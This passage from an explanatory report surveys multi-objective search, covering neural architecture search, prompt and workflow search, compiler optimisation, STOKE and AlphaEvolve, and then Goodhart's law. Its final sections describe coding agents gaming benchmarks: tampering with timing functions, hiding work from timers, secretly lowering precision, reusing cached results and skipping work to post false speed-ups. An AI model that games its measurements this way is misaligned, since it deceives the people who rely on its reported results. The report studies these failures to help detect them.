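Suppose A, B and C from the earlier example are scored on accuracy and cost, each rescaled so that the best version scores 0 and the worst scores 1. Ignoring the small extra term, equal weights give C a score of 0.36 and A and B 0.50 each, so the next experiment tries to improve on C. If the next draw puts a weight of 0.9 on accuracy, A has the lowest score, 0.10, and the following experiment tries to improve on A. With the Tchebycheff score, the changing weights spread the experiments along the whole front, including versions such as C.

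Knowles found that ParEGO did better than NSGA-II in tests limited to 100 and 250 experiments, particularly in its worst runs. The open-source library BoTorch still includes an updated version of ParEGO.

Expected hypervolume improvement predicts each objective, without random weights, and picks the design with the largest expected addition to the region the front covers. With a reference point of 50% accuracy and $2, a design certain to solve 62% of tasks for $1.05 would add 1 × 0.55 = 0.55 to the region covered by A, B and C. A second design costs $1.20 and is equally likely to solve 65% or 60%. The better outcome would add 4 × 0.40 = 1.6, and the worse one would add nothing because C dominates it. The expected gain is 0.8, so the system tests the second design.

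Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2020), in *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, found a faster way to calculate expected hypervolume improvement. Their method can also choose several experiments to run in parallel without double-counting the improvement that two designs share. It outperformed a version of ParEGO and other methods on four test problems, including one about car crash safety. Choosing the next car design took 68 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with under two seconds for ParEGO, but the difference matters little when each test takes hours.

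Daulton and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes noise-free measurements, which is a serious limitation for agents. A lucky run enlarges the recorded front, and a real improvement nearby then seems to add little. *Which Model for Which Role?* cites a later variant that allows for noise. The designer must still supply the reference point, and the calculation becomes much harder as the number of objectives grows.

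### Measuring the cheap objectives first

Counting a network's parameters is much faster than measuring its accuracy, which requires training. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Efficient Multi-objective Neural Architecture Search via Lamarckian Evolution*, used this difference to design a search method called LEMONADE. It makes many altered copies of the networks on the current Pareto front and evaluates all of them on the objectives that don't require training, such as parameter count. It then trains only a few, choosing each copy with a probability inversely proportional to how crowded the front is near it on those objectives.

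LEMONADE favors new designs whose sizes are rare on the front. If the front has nine networks with about a million parameters each and one with about 100,000, a new design with 100,000 parameters is roughly nine times as likely to be selected for training as one with a million. If LEMONADE favored small designs instead, it would use its training budget on tiny networks.

It also saves training time by starting each copy with its parent's weights. When the search adds a layer, it sets the new weights so that the layer initially passes its input through unchanged, which makes the larger network exactly as accurate as its parent at the start. Removing a layer usually lowers accuracy, so the search briefly trains the affected layers to imitate the parent.

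Elsken and colleagues ran LEMONADE with five objectives: number of parameters, number of operations, running time, and accuracy on each of two image datasets. It produced a front of about 300 networks in 80 GPU-days, against 2,000 for the search behind NASNet. In a separate experiment with two objectives, they compared networks trained in the same way. LEMONADE's network with 47,000 parameters had an error rate of 8.9%, compared with 10.0% for a 48,000-parameter network found by random search and 12.0% for a NASNet scaled down to 38,000 parameters. At about 3.3 million parameters, LEMONADE and NASNet were almost equal, with error rates of 3.6% and 3.7%.

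The NASNet search optimised only for accuracy. Shrinking the network it found apparently worked worse than picking small networks at random, though the random network was somewhat larger. An agent tuned for accuracy and then trimmed to save money could perform poorly in the same way.

A system can measure fewer properties of a coding agent without running tasks. It can count the words in a prompt or check that the code compiles, but it usually has to run tasks to find out how long they take and what they cost.

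### Training once for many devices

Cai and colleagues trained one large network instead of a separate one for each device. They then fine-tuned it so that parts of it would also work alone, with smaller filters, fewer layers and narrower layers. This took about 1,200 GPU-hours and produced a network containing more than 10¹⁹ usable smaller ones.

There are too many networks to test them all, so Cai and colleagues measured the accuracy of 16,000 and trained a predictor on the results, which took another 40 GPU-hours. They also made a table of latencies for each device. A search can then use the predictions to find a suitable network for a given device and time limit almost immediately.

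"Once-for-All" reports that training one network to serve 40 devices takes about 1,200 GPU-hours in total, compared with 1.6 million for MnasNet. ProxylessNAS needs less compute than MnasNet, at 500 GPU-hours per device or 20,000 for 40, but training once still uses fewer GPU-hours from the third device onwards.

The saving did not reduce accuracy. On a Pixel 1, the selected network reached 76.0% accuracy at 58 milliseconds, while MobileNetV3-Large reached 75.2% at the same speed. Another 75 passes over the training data raised accuracy to 76.9% but took 75 GPU-hours per device. When smaller networks were not introduced gradually during training, accuracy was only 72.4%.

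### Prompts and agents

More recent searches often use a language model to propose designs. Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *LLM-NAS*, found that the model kept proposing networks from a small part of the available range and missed whole bands of latency. They divided the range by complexity and made the model search each part. At similar accuracy, the resulting networks had up to 54% lower latency than those from other methods. A self-improving agent also relies on a language model for ideas, so its archive may stay narrow even if its acceptance rule allows variety.

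In *MO-CAPO*, Büssing, Schlager and colleagues (2026) search for prompts that are accurate and cheap to use. Like Qian and colleagues, they price input and output tokens separately. For the model Mistral-3.2-24B, they use average prices of $0.08 per million input tokens and $0.32 per million output tokens. A prompt that uses 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens per call therefore costs $112 per million calls.

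A language model combines and rewrites existing prompts, and the system tests each new prompt on a block of 30 examples. It then compares the new prompt with the most similar one on the Pareto front, using the same examples. If the prompt on the front dominates the new one, testing stops. Otherwise, the system adds more blocks. This resembles successive halving, which repeatedly drops weak candidates and tests the rest for longer. Thirty examples are very few, but a new prompt that uses fewer resources than the one on the front cannot be rejected for low accuracy alone, because the prompt on the front does not dominate it. Rejected prompts can also remain available for creating new ones.

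Büssing and colleagues tested MO-CAPO with three language models on four tasks, running each combination three times with a budget of 7.5 million tokens. They simulated 500 users with different preferences, chose the best prompt for each user on the development data, and scored those prompts on test data. MO-CAPO did best in eight of the 12 combinations. An NSGA-II search that tested every prompt on all 300 development examples did best in three, and the unoptimised prompts did best in one.

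Several of these wins are smaller than the variation between runs. The evidence that MO-CAPO saves tests is stronger. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it tried 234 prompts with Qwen3-30B, while the NSGA-II search tried 41. There was also no statistically significant difference in accuracy between its most accurate prompts and those from GEPA and CAPO, two methods aimed at accuracy.

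The cost objective mainly controlled prompt length. Setting the input price to zero more than doubled input tokens on GSM8K and more than tripled them on classifying sentences as subjective or objective. Setting the output price to zero raised output tokens by about 1% and 39% on the same two tasks, respectively. Büssing and colleagues point out that the search controls prompt length directly but can influence answer length only through the prompt's instructions.

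*Which Model for Which Role?* accounts for the fact that an agent that is expensive to run is also expensive to test. If an assignment of models to roles costs D per query, testing it on B queries costs about B × D. The search alternates between seeking higher quality and lower cost, and it considers the price of each test when choosing what to test next. When no further test seems worth its price, the search halves the weight on price so that it can try more expensive assignments. It recommends assignments using cautious estimates, with quality adjusted down and cost adjusted up by one standard deviation.

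On one benchmark, this method found an average of 89% of the front, with no false entries, using a tenth of the resources needed to test everything. Across eight benchmarks with up to 1,681 assignments each, it found most of the front using 30% of the resources needed for full testing.

*MoFlow* (Lu, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) also searches over the structure of the workflow. It builds each workflow step by step and, at every step, stores the set of trade-offs that can still be reached. After one search over accuracy, cost, latency, robustness and consistency, a user can enter weights and get a workflow without further calls to a language model. Lu and colleagues compared it with six earlier methods on six benchmarks, rerunning those methods for each of 11 sets of weights. MoFlow's average hypervolume was 10.9% higher than the best rival's. A version that learned from the logs of earlier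 runs gained 12.8% and was at least 17 times cheaper, though the earlier runs have to be paid for first. Because the lookup uses a weighted sum, MoFlow can store a workflow like C but will never return it.

### When the search can change itself

In all these systems the search procedure stays fixed. MnasNet's controller learns from its rewards, but no network it proposes can change how the controller learns, which layers it may use or how the phone times each network. A bad proposal therefore wastes one test, whereas a self-improving agent that accepts a bad change to the code that writes its patches may make every later patch worse, including any attempt to repair the damage.

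Some of the methods still work in that setting. An agent's designer can time real tasks instead of counting tokens, run free checks before paid ones, and stop testing a patch once it is clearly worse than a similar version. Predictors are harder to transfer. Cai and colleagues could train theirs on random samples because they had listed every possible layer and filter size in advance, but when an agent writes itself a new tool, that tool is outside the range of options on which anyone could have trained a predictor.

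A fixed search can also treat two designs with the same accuracy and latency as interchangeable, because neither will help design the next one. Two coding agents with identical scores, however, may differ greatly in improvement potential. Even LEMONADE, where copies inherit their parents' weights, chooses parents by how sparsely populated the region around them is, not by how their descendants performed. To use these methods unchanged, a designer can freeze the code that proposes patches and let the search modify only the code that does the ordinary work. If the proposing code may change too, its quality needs to be measured separately.

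## How compilers trade running time, code size and compile time

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Many instruction sequences compute the same results, and an optimising compiler searches for one that runs fast or takes up little space. A more thorough search makes compilation take longer. Compiler engineers have therefore spent decades trading off running time, code size and compile time, a problem much like that of improving an agent.

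Correctness is a constraint rather than one of those objectives. For every valid input, the optimised program must give the same results as the original, however much time a few wrong results could save. A compiler's developers couldn't judge how much time saved would justify a wrong result anyway, because they don't know whether a program will draw a game or calculate a dose of medicine.

Most compilers meet this constraint by separating the transformations, which engineers write to preserve a program's meaning, from the heuristics, or rules of thumb, that decide where to apply them. If the transformations are sound, a bad heuristic can make a program slow or too large, but not incorrect. Researchers can therefore let a search program or a neural network make these decisions with little risk to correctness.

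### Optimisation levels

GCC turns on more than 100 options at optimisation level -O3. Few users want to choose them individually, so compilers offer a handful of standard levels. The table summarises the level descriptions in GCC's *Options That Control Optimization*.

| Level | What the compiler does | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| -O0 | Skips most optimisations, so that compiling is quick and debugging is easy | Running time and code size |
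| -O1 | Reduces size and running time where this takes little compile time | Some running time |
| -O2 | Applies nearly all optimisations that don't trade space for speed | Compile time |
| -O3 | Adds further optimisations, many of which restructure or copy loops | Compile time and often code size |
| -Os | Applies -O2 without the options that often enlarge code | Some running time |
| -Oz | Reduces size aggressively, even if the program then executes more instructions | More running time |

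Each level makes a fixed trade-off between running time, code size and compile time, which the developers chose for programs in general. On a particular program, one level may be better than another on at least one of these measures and worse on none. -O2 would be better than -O3 in this sense for the three programs that Curtsinger and Berger found ran slower at -O3, if -O3 also took longer to compile them and made them no smaller. GCC's *Optimization Levels* warns that the gain in speed and the increase in compile time both depend on the program and the hardware, and advises users to experiment.

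*PEAK* (2008) reports a 12% improvement over -O3 from choosing among that level's options for each program, though memory layout alone can change a measured running time by nearly as much. Faster ways of rating each combination of options cut the average tuning time from 2.19 hours to 5.85 minutes, and the resulting programs were at least as fast.

An evolutionary search like NSGA-II can also design a compiler's optimization levels. It treats each option as on or off, compiles a set of test programs with each combination it tries, and keeps the Pareto front over running time, code size and compile time. Developers can then offer a few points from the front as standard levels. With 100 options there are about 10³⁰ combinations, so the search can only sample them, and its front holds only for the test programs and machine it used.

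How much compile time matters depends on how often people compile. A programmer who rebuilds a project 50 times a day may want -O0, while a company can take hours to compile a release that millions of people will run. A just-in-time compiler works while the program is running, so it has to save at least as much time during that run as it spends compiling.

### Steps that look bad alone

A compiler applies its optimisations in successive passes, each of which rewrites the program. One of the most important passes is inlining, which replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's body. Every copy takes up space, but inlining saves the time spent on the call and often lets later passes simplify the copy. If a call always passes zero, for example, a later pass can delete any code in the copy that handles other values.

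Suppose a program calls a 70-byte function from two places, and each inlined copy adds 30 bytes after simplification. Inlining the first call makes the program 30 bytes larger. Inlining the second adds another 30 bytes, but nothing calls the original function any more, so the compiler can delete it and save 70. The program ends up 10 bytes smaller. A compiler that made only changes that immediately shrink the program would not inline the first call, so it would miss the 10-byte saving.

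Passes affect each other in the same way. One pass may enlarge the program and give another something to optimize, or remove the pattern that a later pass needs. Choosing which passes to run, and in what order, is the phase-ordering problem. *Piecewise Holistic Autotuning of Parallel Programs* notes that version 3.4 of LLVM had more than 60 passes. That allows more than 60³⁰, or about 2 × 10⁵³, different sequences of 30 passes.

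Touati and Barthou proved that finding the best sequence of optimisation passes is undecidable in two general schemes of optimising compilation, so no algorithm can solve every case. Setting a maximum sequence length makes the problem finite, as a limit does with Moser and colleagues' theorem, but 10⁵³ sequences are still far too many to test.

Recent systems use language models to suggest a sequence of compiler passes. *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter model that only names the passes, leaving the compiler to apply them and keep the program correct. In *Compiler-R1* (2025), Pan, Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to choose passes. Its sequences produced programs with 8.46% fewer instructions than LLVM's -Oz, on average over seven datasets. The prompt in *AwareCompiler* (2025) tells the model to count the instructions after applying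 its sequence and to change strategy if -Oz does better.

These systems count instructions in the compiler's intermediate representation, an internal form of the program that isn't yet specific to a processor. The count is quick and free of noise, but it is a proxy for size and speed, because instructions differ in length and running time, and one inside a loop may run a million times.

Letting a model rewrite the code itself gives it more freedom but removes the built-in protection against errors. The 2026 survey *The New Compiler Stack* cites a 2025 comparison in which language models struggled to optimise large programs directly. Models have improved considerably since then, but a rewritten program still needs a separate check that it does the same thing as the original.

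### Learning when to inline

*MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) replaced LLVM's inlining heuristic with a small neural network. For each call, the network takes 11 numbers, such as the size of the called function and how many other places call it, and outputs whether to inline the call. The old code still checks whether the inlining is legal and carries it out.

They chose code size as the objective because it is easy to measure and free of noise. Ideally, the network would receive a reward after each inlining:

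reward = caller's size before − caller's size after + size of the called function, if the compiler can delete it

In the example above, the first step would earn −30 and the second −30 + 70 = 40. Reinforcement learning tries to maximise the total, 10, so it can learn to accept the early loss. However, the compiler doesn't know the final sizes when it makes these decisions, because later passes will change the code. Trofin and colleagues therefore finish compiling, measure the size once, and credit the total saving to all the decisions together. This captures the delayed gains but needs more training data, because a good decision gets the same credit as a poor one made in the same compilation.

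To save training time, the network was first taught to imitate the old heuristic, then improved by trial and error. Training on a Google search application took about 12 hours on 100 parallel workers and reduced the application's code size by 4.95% compared with -Oz. A simpler method, which randomly varies the network's weights and moves towards the variants that score well, achieved 3.74% after 60 hours on 488 workers. With a deeper network and 150 hours, the simpler method reached 5.94%, about one percentage point more than trial and error, but used about 60 times as many worker-hours.

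The trained network takes much less compute to use. It made inlining about 10% slower on a large file, but inlining is only a small part of compilation, so total compile time rose by about 1%. Trofin and colleagues also capped how much the program may grow during inlining. Without this cap, a network that gave poor inlining decisions on unfamiliar code could produce a correct program so large that later passes would take far too long.

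Register allocation, the choice of which values to keep in the processor's few fastest storage slots, mainly affects speed. *The Next 700 ML-Enabled Compiler Optimizations* (2023) mentions two learned register allocators for LLVM. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) instead used AlphaEvolve to have a language model write the heuristic as ordinary code. Their short rule for register allocation matched the hand-designed policy on a large workload.

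The work on inlining started from a rule that never inlines anything. The language model rewrote the rule but left its numerical thresholds open, and a separate tuning program found good values for them. This reduced the share of invalid candidates from over 65% to 13%. It also cut the search application's size by more than 5% in about five hours, while the language model alone took a day and a half to reach 5.23%.

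On more than ten other programs, the resulting rule reduced size by an average of 8.79%, compared with 8.52% for the neural network that LLVM was using. The margin is narrow, and the network was about two years old. Magellan also had a better measure of success, since it scored the finished program, while the network's training had scored separately compiled pieces. The rule's more obvious advantage is that an engineer can read its 143 lines, compared with 2,115 in the hand-written version, though Chen and colleagues caution that a rule for both size and speed might be longer.

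Speed proved harder to improve. Testing each candidate meant compiling and running a large program, and the timings were noisy. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search stalled after 60 iterations at a rule 2.4% worse than LLVM's own. Gemini 3 Pro, starting from the same rule that never inlines, had not beaten LLVM after 100 iterations, which took about a week. Chen and colleagues then started Gemini 3 Pro from the best rule of the first search, and it found a rule that beat LLVM's.

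An acceptance rule that compared every candidate with LLVM's heuristic would have rejected that starting point because it was 2.4% worse. It had more potential for improvement than its score reflected. However, some of the later gain may simply come from more searching, since the final run built on 60 earlier iterations.

### Searching through wrong programs

Superoptimisation looks for the best possible instruction sequence for a small piece of code. *Beyond the Phase Ordering Problem* (2024) distinguishes it from phase ordering because it searches among the processor's instructions and isn't limited to the transformations in a compiler's passes. Early superoptimisers listed all short programs in order of length, which quickly becomes impossible as programs grow.

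Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, built a system called STOKE that searches at random. It repeatedly makes a change to a sequence of up to 50 instructions, such as replacing one instruction or swapping two, and calculates

cost = incorrectness + slowness

To measure incorrectness, STOKE runs the rewritten code on 32 test inputs and counts the bits of output that differ from the original program's. It adds penalties for faults such as reading forbidden memory. It estimates running time by adding up the typical delay of each instruction, because running the code often enough to time it would take too long.

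STOKE accepts every change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost, STOKE accepts it with probability

e^(−0.1 × increase in cost)

An increase of 1 therefore has a 90% chance of acceptance, an increase of 10 has a 37% chance, and an increase of 50 has less than 1%. Accepting some bad changes lets the search leave a program that no single change can improve.

*Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) writes STOKE's score as a sum of a program's errors and its delay, with an explicit weight on each, where lower is better. With equal weights, a program that gets two bits wrong but saves 20 units of delay scores better than the correct one. STOKE may continue its search from such a program but will never return it to the user, because the final answer must be correct.

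When a candidate passes every test, STOKE uses a theorem prover to check whether it matches the original for all possible inputs. If it doesn't, the prover supplies an input on which they differ, and STOKE adds this input to its tests. The prover can check fewer than 100 candidates a second, while STOKE can run almost 500,000 tests a second, so proving every intermediate program would have made the search far too slow. At the end, STOKE measures the real running times of the candidates within 20% of the lowest cost and returns the fastest.

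STOKE also saves time by rejecting some changes before finishing their tests. Before testing a change, it draws the random number that will decide whether to accept it, then calculates the highest cost that would pass. If the current cost is 20 and the number is 0.5, the limit is 20 + 6.9 = 26.9. STOKE stops testing as soon as the running total exceeds this limit. On one program, this nearly tripled the number of changes it could try per second.

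That program was Montgomery multiplication, a routine used in encryption. GCC at -O3 builds a large product from four smaller multiplications. STOKE found a version that uses a single, wider multiplication instruction and runs 1.6 times as fast as GCC's, slightly faster than experts' handwritten code. Any series of small edits from GCC's version to STOKE's makes the program incorrect or slower at some point. A search limited to correct programs would have to add the new method beside the old one, slowing the program with each addition, before deleting the old one.

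Schkufza and colleagues found that STOKE almost never took that route in a reasonable time, so they split the search into two phases. The first starts from random instructions and considers only correctness, so it can arrive at an entirely different method. The second starts from correct programs and uses the full cost to make them faster. Each phase ran for 30 minutes on a cluster of 40 machines.

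The first phase depends on partial credit. If the right answer is 1111 and the program leaves 0000 in the required register (a storage slot in the processor), a simple count of wrong bits gives four. But the program may have computed 1111 and left it in another register. STOKE gives credit for this and adds only a small penalty for the wrong location. Without that credit, the first phase did only slightly better than random search in the time available.

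Partial credit can also mislead. One benchmark program rounds a number up to the next power of two, which has a single 1 in binary. A program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong per test, so it looks nearly correct. For similar reasons, the first phase failed on three of the 25 small programs in that collection. The second phase still improved those three by starting from the original code, and the results ran about as fast as code from production compilers.

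STOKE can't optimise across loops either. On a program that doubles every number in a linked list, it improved the loop body but left in two unnecessary memory operations per iteration, and its code ran slower than GCC's.

Systems based on language models treat wrong programs differently. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve returns only correct, high-ranking programs to its database. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) improves kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips, and combines compilation, correctness and speed-up into one score. It also gives the model the error logs, which can explain a failure much better than a count of wrong bits.

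*KernelEvolve* (2025), a similar system at Meta, tested one of its kernels over a range of input sizes, because a kernel tuned for one size may be slow on another. The kernel was no slower than before at any size tested, and at most sizes it ran 1.2 to 2.0 times as fast. Tests on sample inputs are weaker evidence than STOKE's proofs, and gaps in the tests have sometimes let generated GPU code score false speed-ups.

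### Losing accuracy within a limit

Compilers let users relax the correctness constraint mainly for arithmetic with fractions. Computers usually store such numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can affect the answer. With the usual 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 digits, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.

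A compiler that keeps a program's arithmetic in its original order can't use some faster orders, such as adding up several parts of a long list at once. GCC's -Ofast setting turns on -ffast-math, which allows such changes. The GCC manual warns that -Ofast enables optimisations that aren't valid for every program that follows the language standard. The setting doesn't limit the resulting error, so the user has to check whether the answers are still accurate enough.

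In automatic precision tuning, the user states the largest acceptable error, and a search program looks for the fastest version of the code that stays within it. The program typically tests which variables can use 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven digits and take half the memory of 64-bit numbers. Twenty variables allow about a million combinations, so the program may lower the precision of whole groups first, then split any group that causes too much error.

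Suppose a program adds up 1,000 positive numbers, and the total may be off by at most one part in 100,000. In 32-bit arithmetic, each of the 999 additions can introduce an error of up to about 6 parts in 100 million. In the worst case, these errors add up to about 6 parts in 100,000, which exceeds the limit. But rounding errors usually cancel in part, so tests on sample inputs would typically show an error of around one part in a million.

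A tuner that relies on tests would therefore accept the 32-bit version, while one that requires a proven bound would reject it. Both would accept a version that stores the 1,000 numbers in 32 bits and the running total in 64. Almost all the rounding then happens once per number, when the program stores it, so the worst-case error is about 6 parts in 100 million. This version still needs only about half the memory of the original.

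### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Google DeepMind's 2025 white paper *AlphaEvolve* describes a case in which faster code speeds up the training of the model that wrote it. AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini models to propose programs. Training Gemini relies heavily on a kernel that multiplies large matrices, or grids of numbers. The kernel splits each multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices.

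AlphaEvolve searched for a heuristic that chooses the tile size. It could not change the multiplication itself, so the kernel remained correct by construction, as in MLGO. The researchers collected matrix shapes from real uses of the kernel, then used half of them to optimise running time and the rest to test whether the heuristic worked on unfamiliar shapes. They ran the candidates on real TPU chips.

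The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than one designed by experts, and this reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. The two figures are consistent if the kernel accounted for about 5% of training time:

0.05 × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.01

Even a kernel that took no time at all would therefore have shortened training by only about 5%. To speed up training much more, AlphaEvolve would have to improve many other parts of the program.

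AlphaEvolve's improvements contribute to its own development, but only weakly. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the white paper, reports that the system improved the training of its own underlying models. A 1% saving shortens a 100-day training run to 99 days or leaves time for slightly more training. It doesn't directly make the resulting model better at proposing programs, and neither document includes measurements of whether a later AlphaEvolve found improvements faster as a result.

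The saving in engineers' time may matter more. According to the white paper, tuning the kernel took days of automated experiments, compared with several months of dedicated engineering. The earlier effort took weeks according to the announcement, so the size of the saving is uncertain, but engineers could repeat the search for every new chip or kernel.

In another experiment, AlphaEvolve edited code that Google's compiler had already optimised for FlashAttention, a kernel used in most language models, and made the kernel 32% faster. Its edits could now change the calculation itself, so the researchers compared each edited version with the original on random inputs, and experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. Like STOKE, this method combines quick tests during the search with a stricter check at the end.

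AlphaEvolve rewrote a circuit for a future TPU chip to reduce its area and power use. It removed some unnecessary bits, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. However, tools that Google uses later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip may have gained little from AlphaEvolve's change.

The white paper also reports that optimizing for several objectives often improves results on the one that matters. Programs that do well on different measures tend to work differently, and showing them to the language model may make its proposals more varied. The paper's ablation experiments, which remove parts of the system one at a time, don't test this claim. If it holds, storing a front could help even a designer who cares about only one measure.

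Google DeepMind's May follow-up, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that engineers now regularly use the system to design TPUs and that new compiler strategies reduce the storage software needs by nearly 9%. The latter probably refers to the work on inlining in *Magellan*. The follow-up doesn't update the 1% figure for Gemini's training. In July, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced the system's general release in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, so other companies can now run the same kind of search on their own training code.

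## When the score stops tracking what was wanted

Compiler engineers can treat correctness as a constraint because they can often prove that an optimised program does the same thing as the original. The designer of a self-improving agent usually has only proxy metrics, which every round of selection pushes upwards. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. This is now called Goodhart's law, and it covers several different failures.

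### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures.

In a regressional failure, the metric equals the true value plus noise, so a very high score is partly due to luck, as with the best of the 20 candidates discussed earlier. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable with any inexact metric. It is often mild, though, because the version with the highest score is still a better choice than a random one.

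That reassurance depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model and finds only a weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. When extreme errors are more common than extreme true values, the highest scores can correlate negatively with the goal. Suppose a timer measures 1,000 patches with true speed-ups of at most 2×. It is accurate to within 2%, except on three broken patches, which it records at over 100×. Ranking by measured speed puts those three first.

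In an extremal failure, a relationship that holds over the usual range breaks down outside it. Among an agent's early versions, those that use fewer tokens may also solve more tasks, because they waste less effort. If the system keeps selecting for fewer tokens, it eventually selects versions that save tokens by not reading the files they need to repair. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this failure as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour changes sharply.

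Causal failure occurs when the metric and the goal are correlated, but raising the metric doesn't advance the goal. Careful agents may write more tests and also fix more bugs, but a patch that makes an agent write ten tests per task doesn't make it more careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers are better only because they tend to be more informative, rewarding length produces longer answers that are no better.

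In adversarial failure, another agent exploits the metric for its own ends. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In a self-improving system, the language model that writes the patches is in the breeders' position, because its task is to raise the score. It could, for example, alter the clock that times the program. The models in the 2022 experiments on overoptimisation were too weak for such strategies, but recent coding agents use them often enough for researchers to count the cases.

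Retesting a winner on fresh tasks corrects for luck, but it doesn't help against a patch that alters the clock, because that patch will win on the fresh tasks too.

### What happens to whatever the score omits

A score can be accurate about everything it covers and still mislead, because it leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about this case. It has four main premises:

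1. The designer values several attributes, and more of any one of them is always better.
2. The attributes compete for limited resources. Once the system has used these up, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
3. The score covers only some of the attributes, and it rises whenever one of those rises.
4. The system keeps optimising until the score is as high as the resources allow.

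If this process settles on a final state, every attribute the score omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a scored attribute, and get a higher score, so the state wouldn't be final.

That result doesn't prove harm, since the gains might outweigh the losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the total value eventually falls below any given level under two further conditions. The first is that every trade-off eventually stops being worthwhile, which is typical when each attribute has diminishing returns. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough to cause that much loss. The result then holds for every incomplete score, regardless of which attributes it includes.

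The paper illustrates the theorem with a content recommender, but the same arithmetic works for a coding agent. Suppose the designer values accuracy, speed, security and readability, the total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The score counts only accuracy and speed.

| Accuracy and speed, each | Security and readability, each | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
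| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The score rises in every row, while the total value peaks at 20 and then falls. As the score gains its last 0.14 points, total value drops by 1.86. A designer who stopped at the second row would be very happy with the incomplete score, but letting the system continue would leave them worse off than at the start.

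Real systems often don't meet the second and fourth premises. A new agent usually wastes resources, so a patch that fixes a bug can raise the scored attributes without lowering the others. A run also stops after perhaps 100 patches, whereas the theorem describes the limit and not how long it takes to reach it. The theorem is therefore a better guide to long runs of well-tuned systems than to the effect of the next patch.

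Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse three remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes fixed. Every gain in score is then a real gain, provided the score values the scored attributes as the designer does. In the example, though, security and readability already use 98 of the 100 units, so the system can't improve. The designer would also have to hold fixed attributes that nobody has listed.

Another remedy is to revise the score at regular intervals, each time including the attributes where a little more resource adds the most value. In the example, the designer scores accuracy and speed until all four attributes reach 5, then stops the system. This is guaranteed to work only if the system changes little between reviews and whatever it takes from the omitted attributes goes to the scored ones. A system that might destroy a lot of security for a tiny gain in speed is safe only if the designer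 switches it off immediately.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state if each attribute has diminishing returns and doesn't take less resource to improve as it rises. At each review, the designer scores only two attributes, the one where more resource would add the most value and the one where it would add the least, and holds the rest at their current levels. Scoring accuracy and security first brings both to 5 and the total to 18. Scoring speed and readability next brings the total to 20. But at every review the designer has to judge what a little more of each attribute is worth, including the ones that are hard to measure.

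### False speed-ups in GPU code

Kernels, the programs that run on graphics chips, provide some of the clearest evidence of proxy failure because researchers can rerun a suspicious one and check its output and timing. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) presents an Nvidia benchmark of 235 kernel problems. When the researchers ran a group of agents on it, automatic checks and a language-model judge rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

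| Category | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly calculating at lower precision | 259 | 6.4% |
| Tampering with the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Doing work where the timer didn't record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Reusing stored results instead of recalculating | 67 | 1.6% |

Lower precision, the most common category, is also the most debatable because it can be a legitimate way to save time. Lin and colleagues allow it on some problems if the results stay within tight error limits. Tampering with a clock cannot be justified this way. The total includes only what the checks caught, and some of those rejections may be mistakes.

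Even a modest rate of false submissions matters when a system keeps the fastest candidate. If 14.5% of submissions are false, independently of each other, a batch of 20 has a 96% chance of containing at least one, and a false submission may well look like the fastest.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an older benchmark that compares generated kernels with PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. Under the original rules, the kernels from GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, ran on average at 1.43 times PyTorch's speed. After two corrections, the average fell to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch.

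One correction was to the baseline, which had run PyTorch without a fast matrix-multiplication mode that users can turn on with one line of code. The other added hidden tests, which multiply the original inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and reject any kernel that gives a wrong answer. These tests catch kernels that skip work but still pass on the original inputs, including one with a recorded speed-up of 374×.

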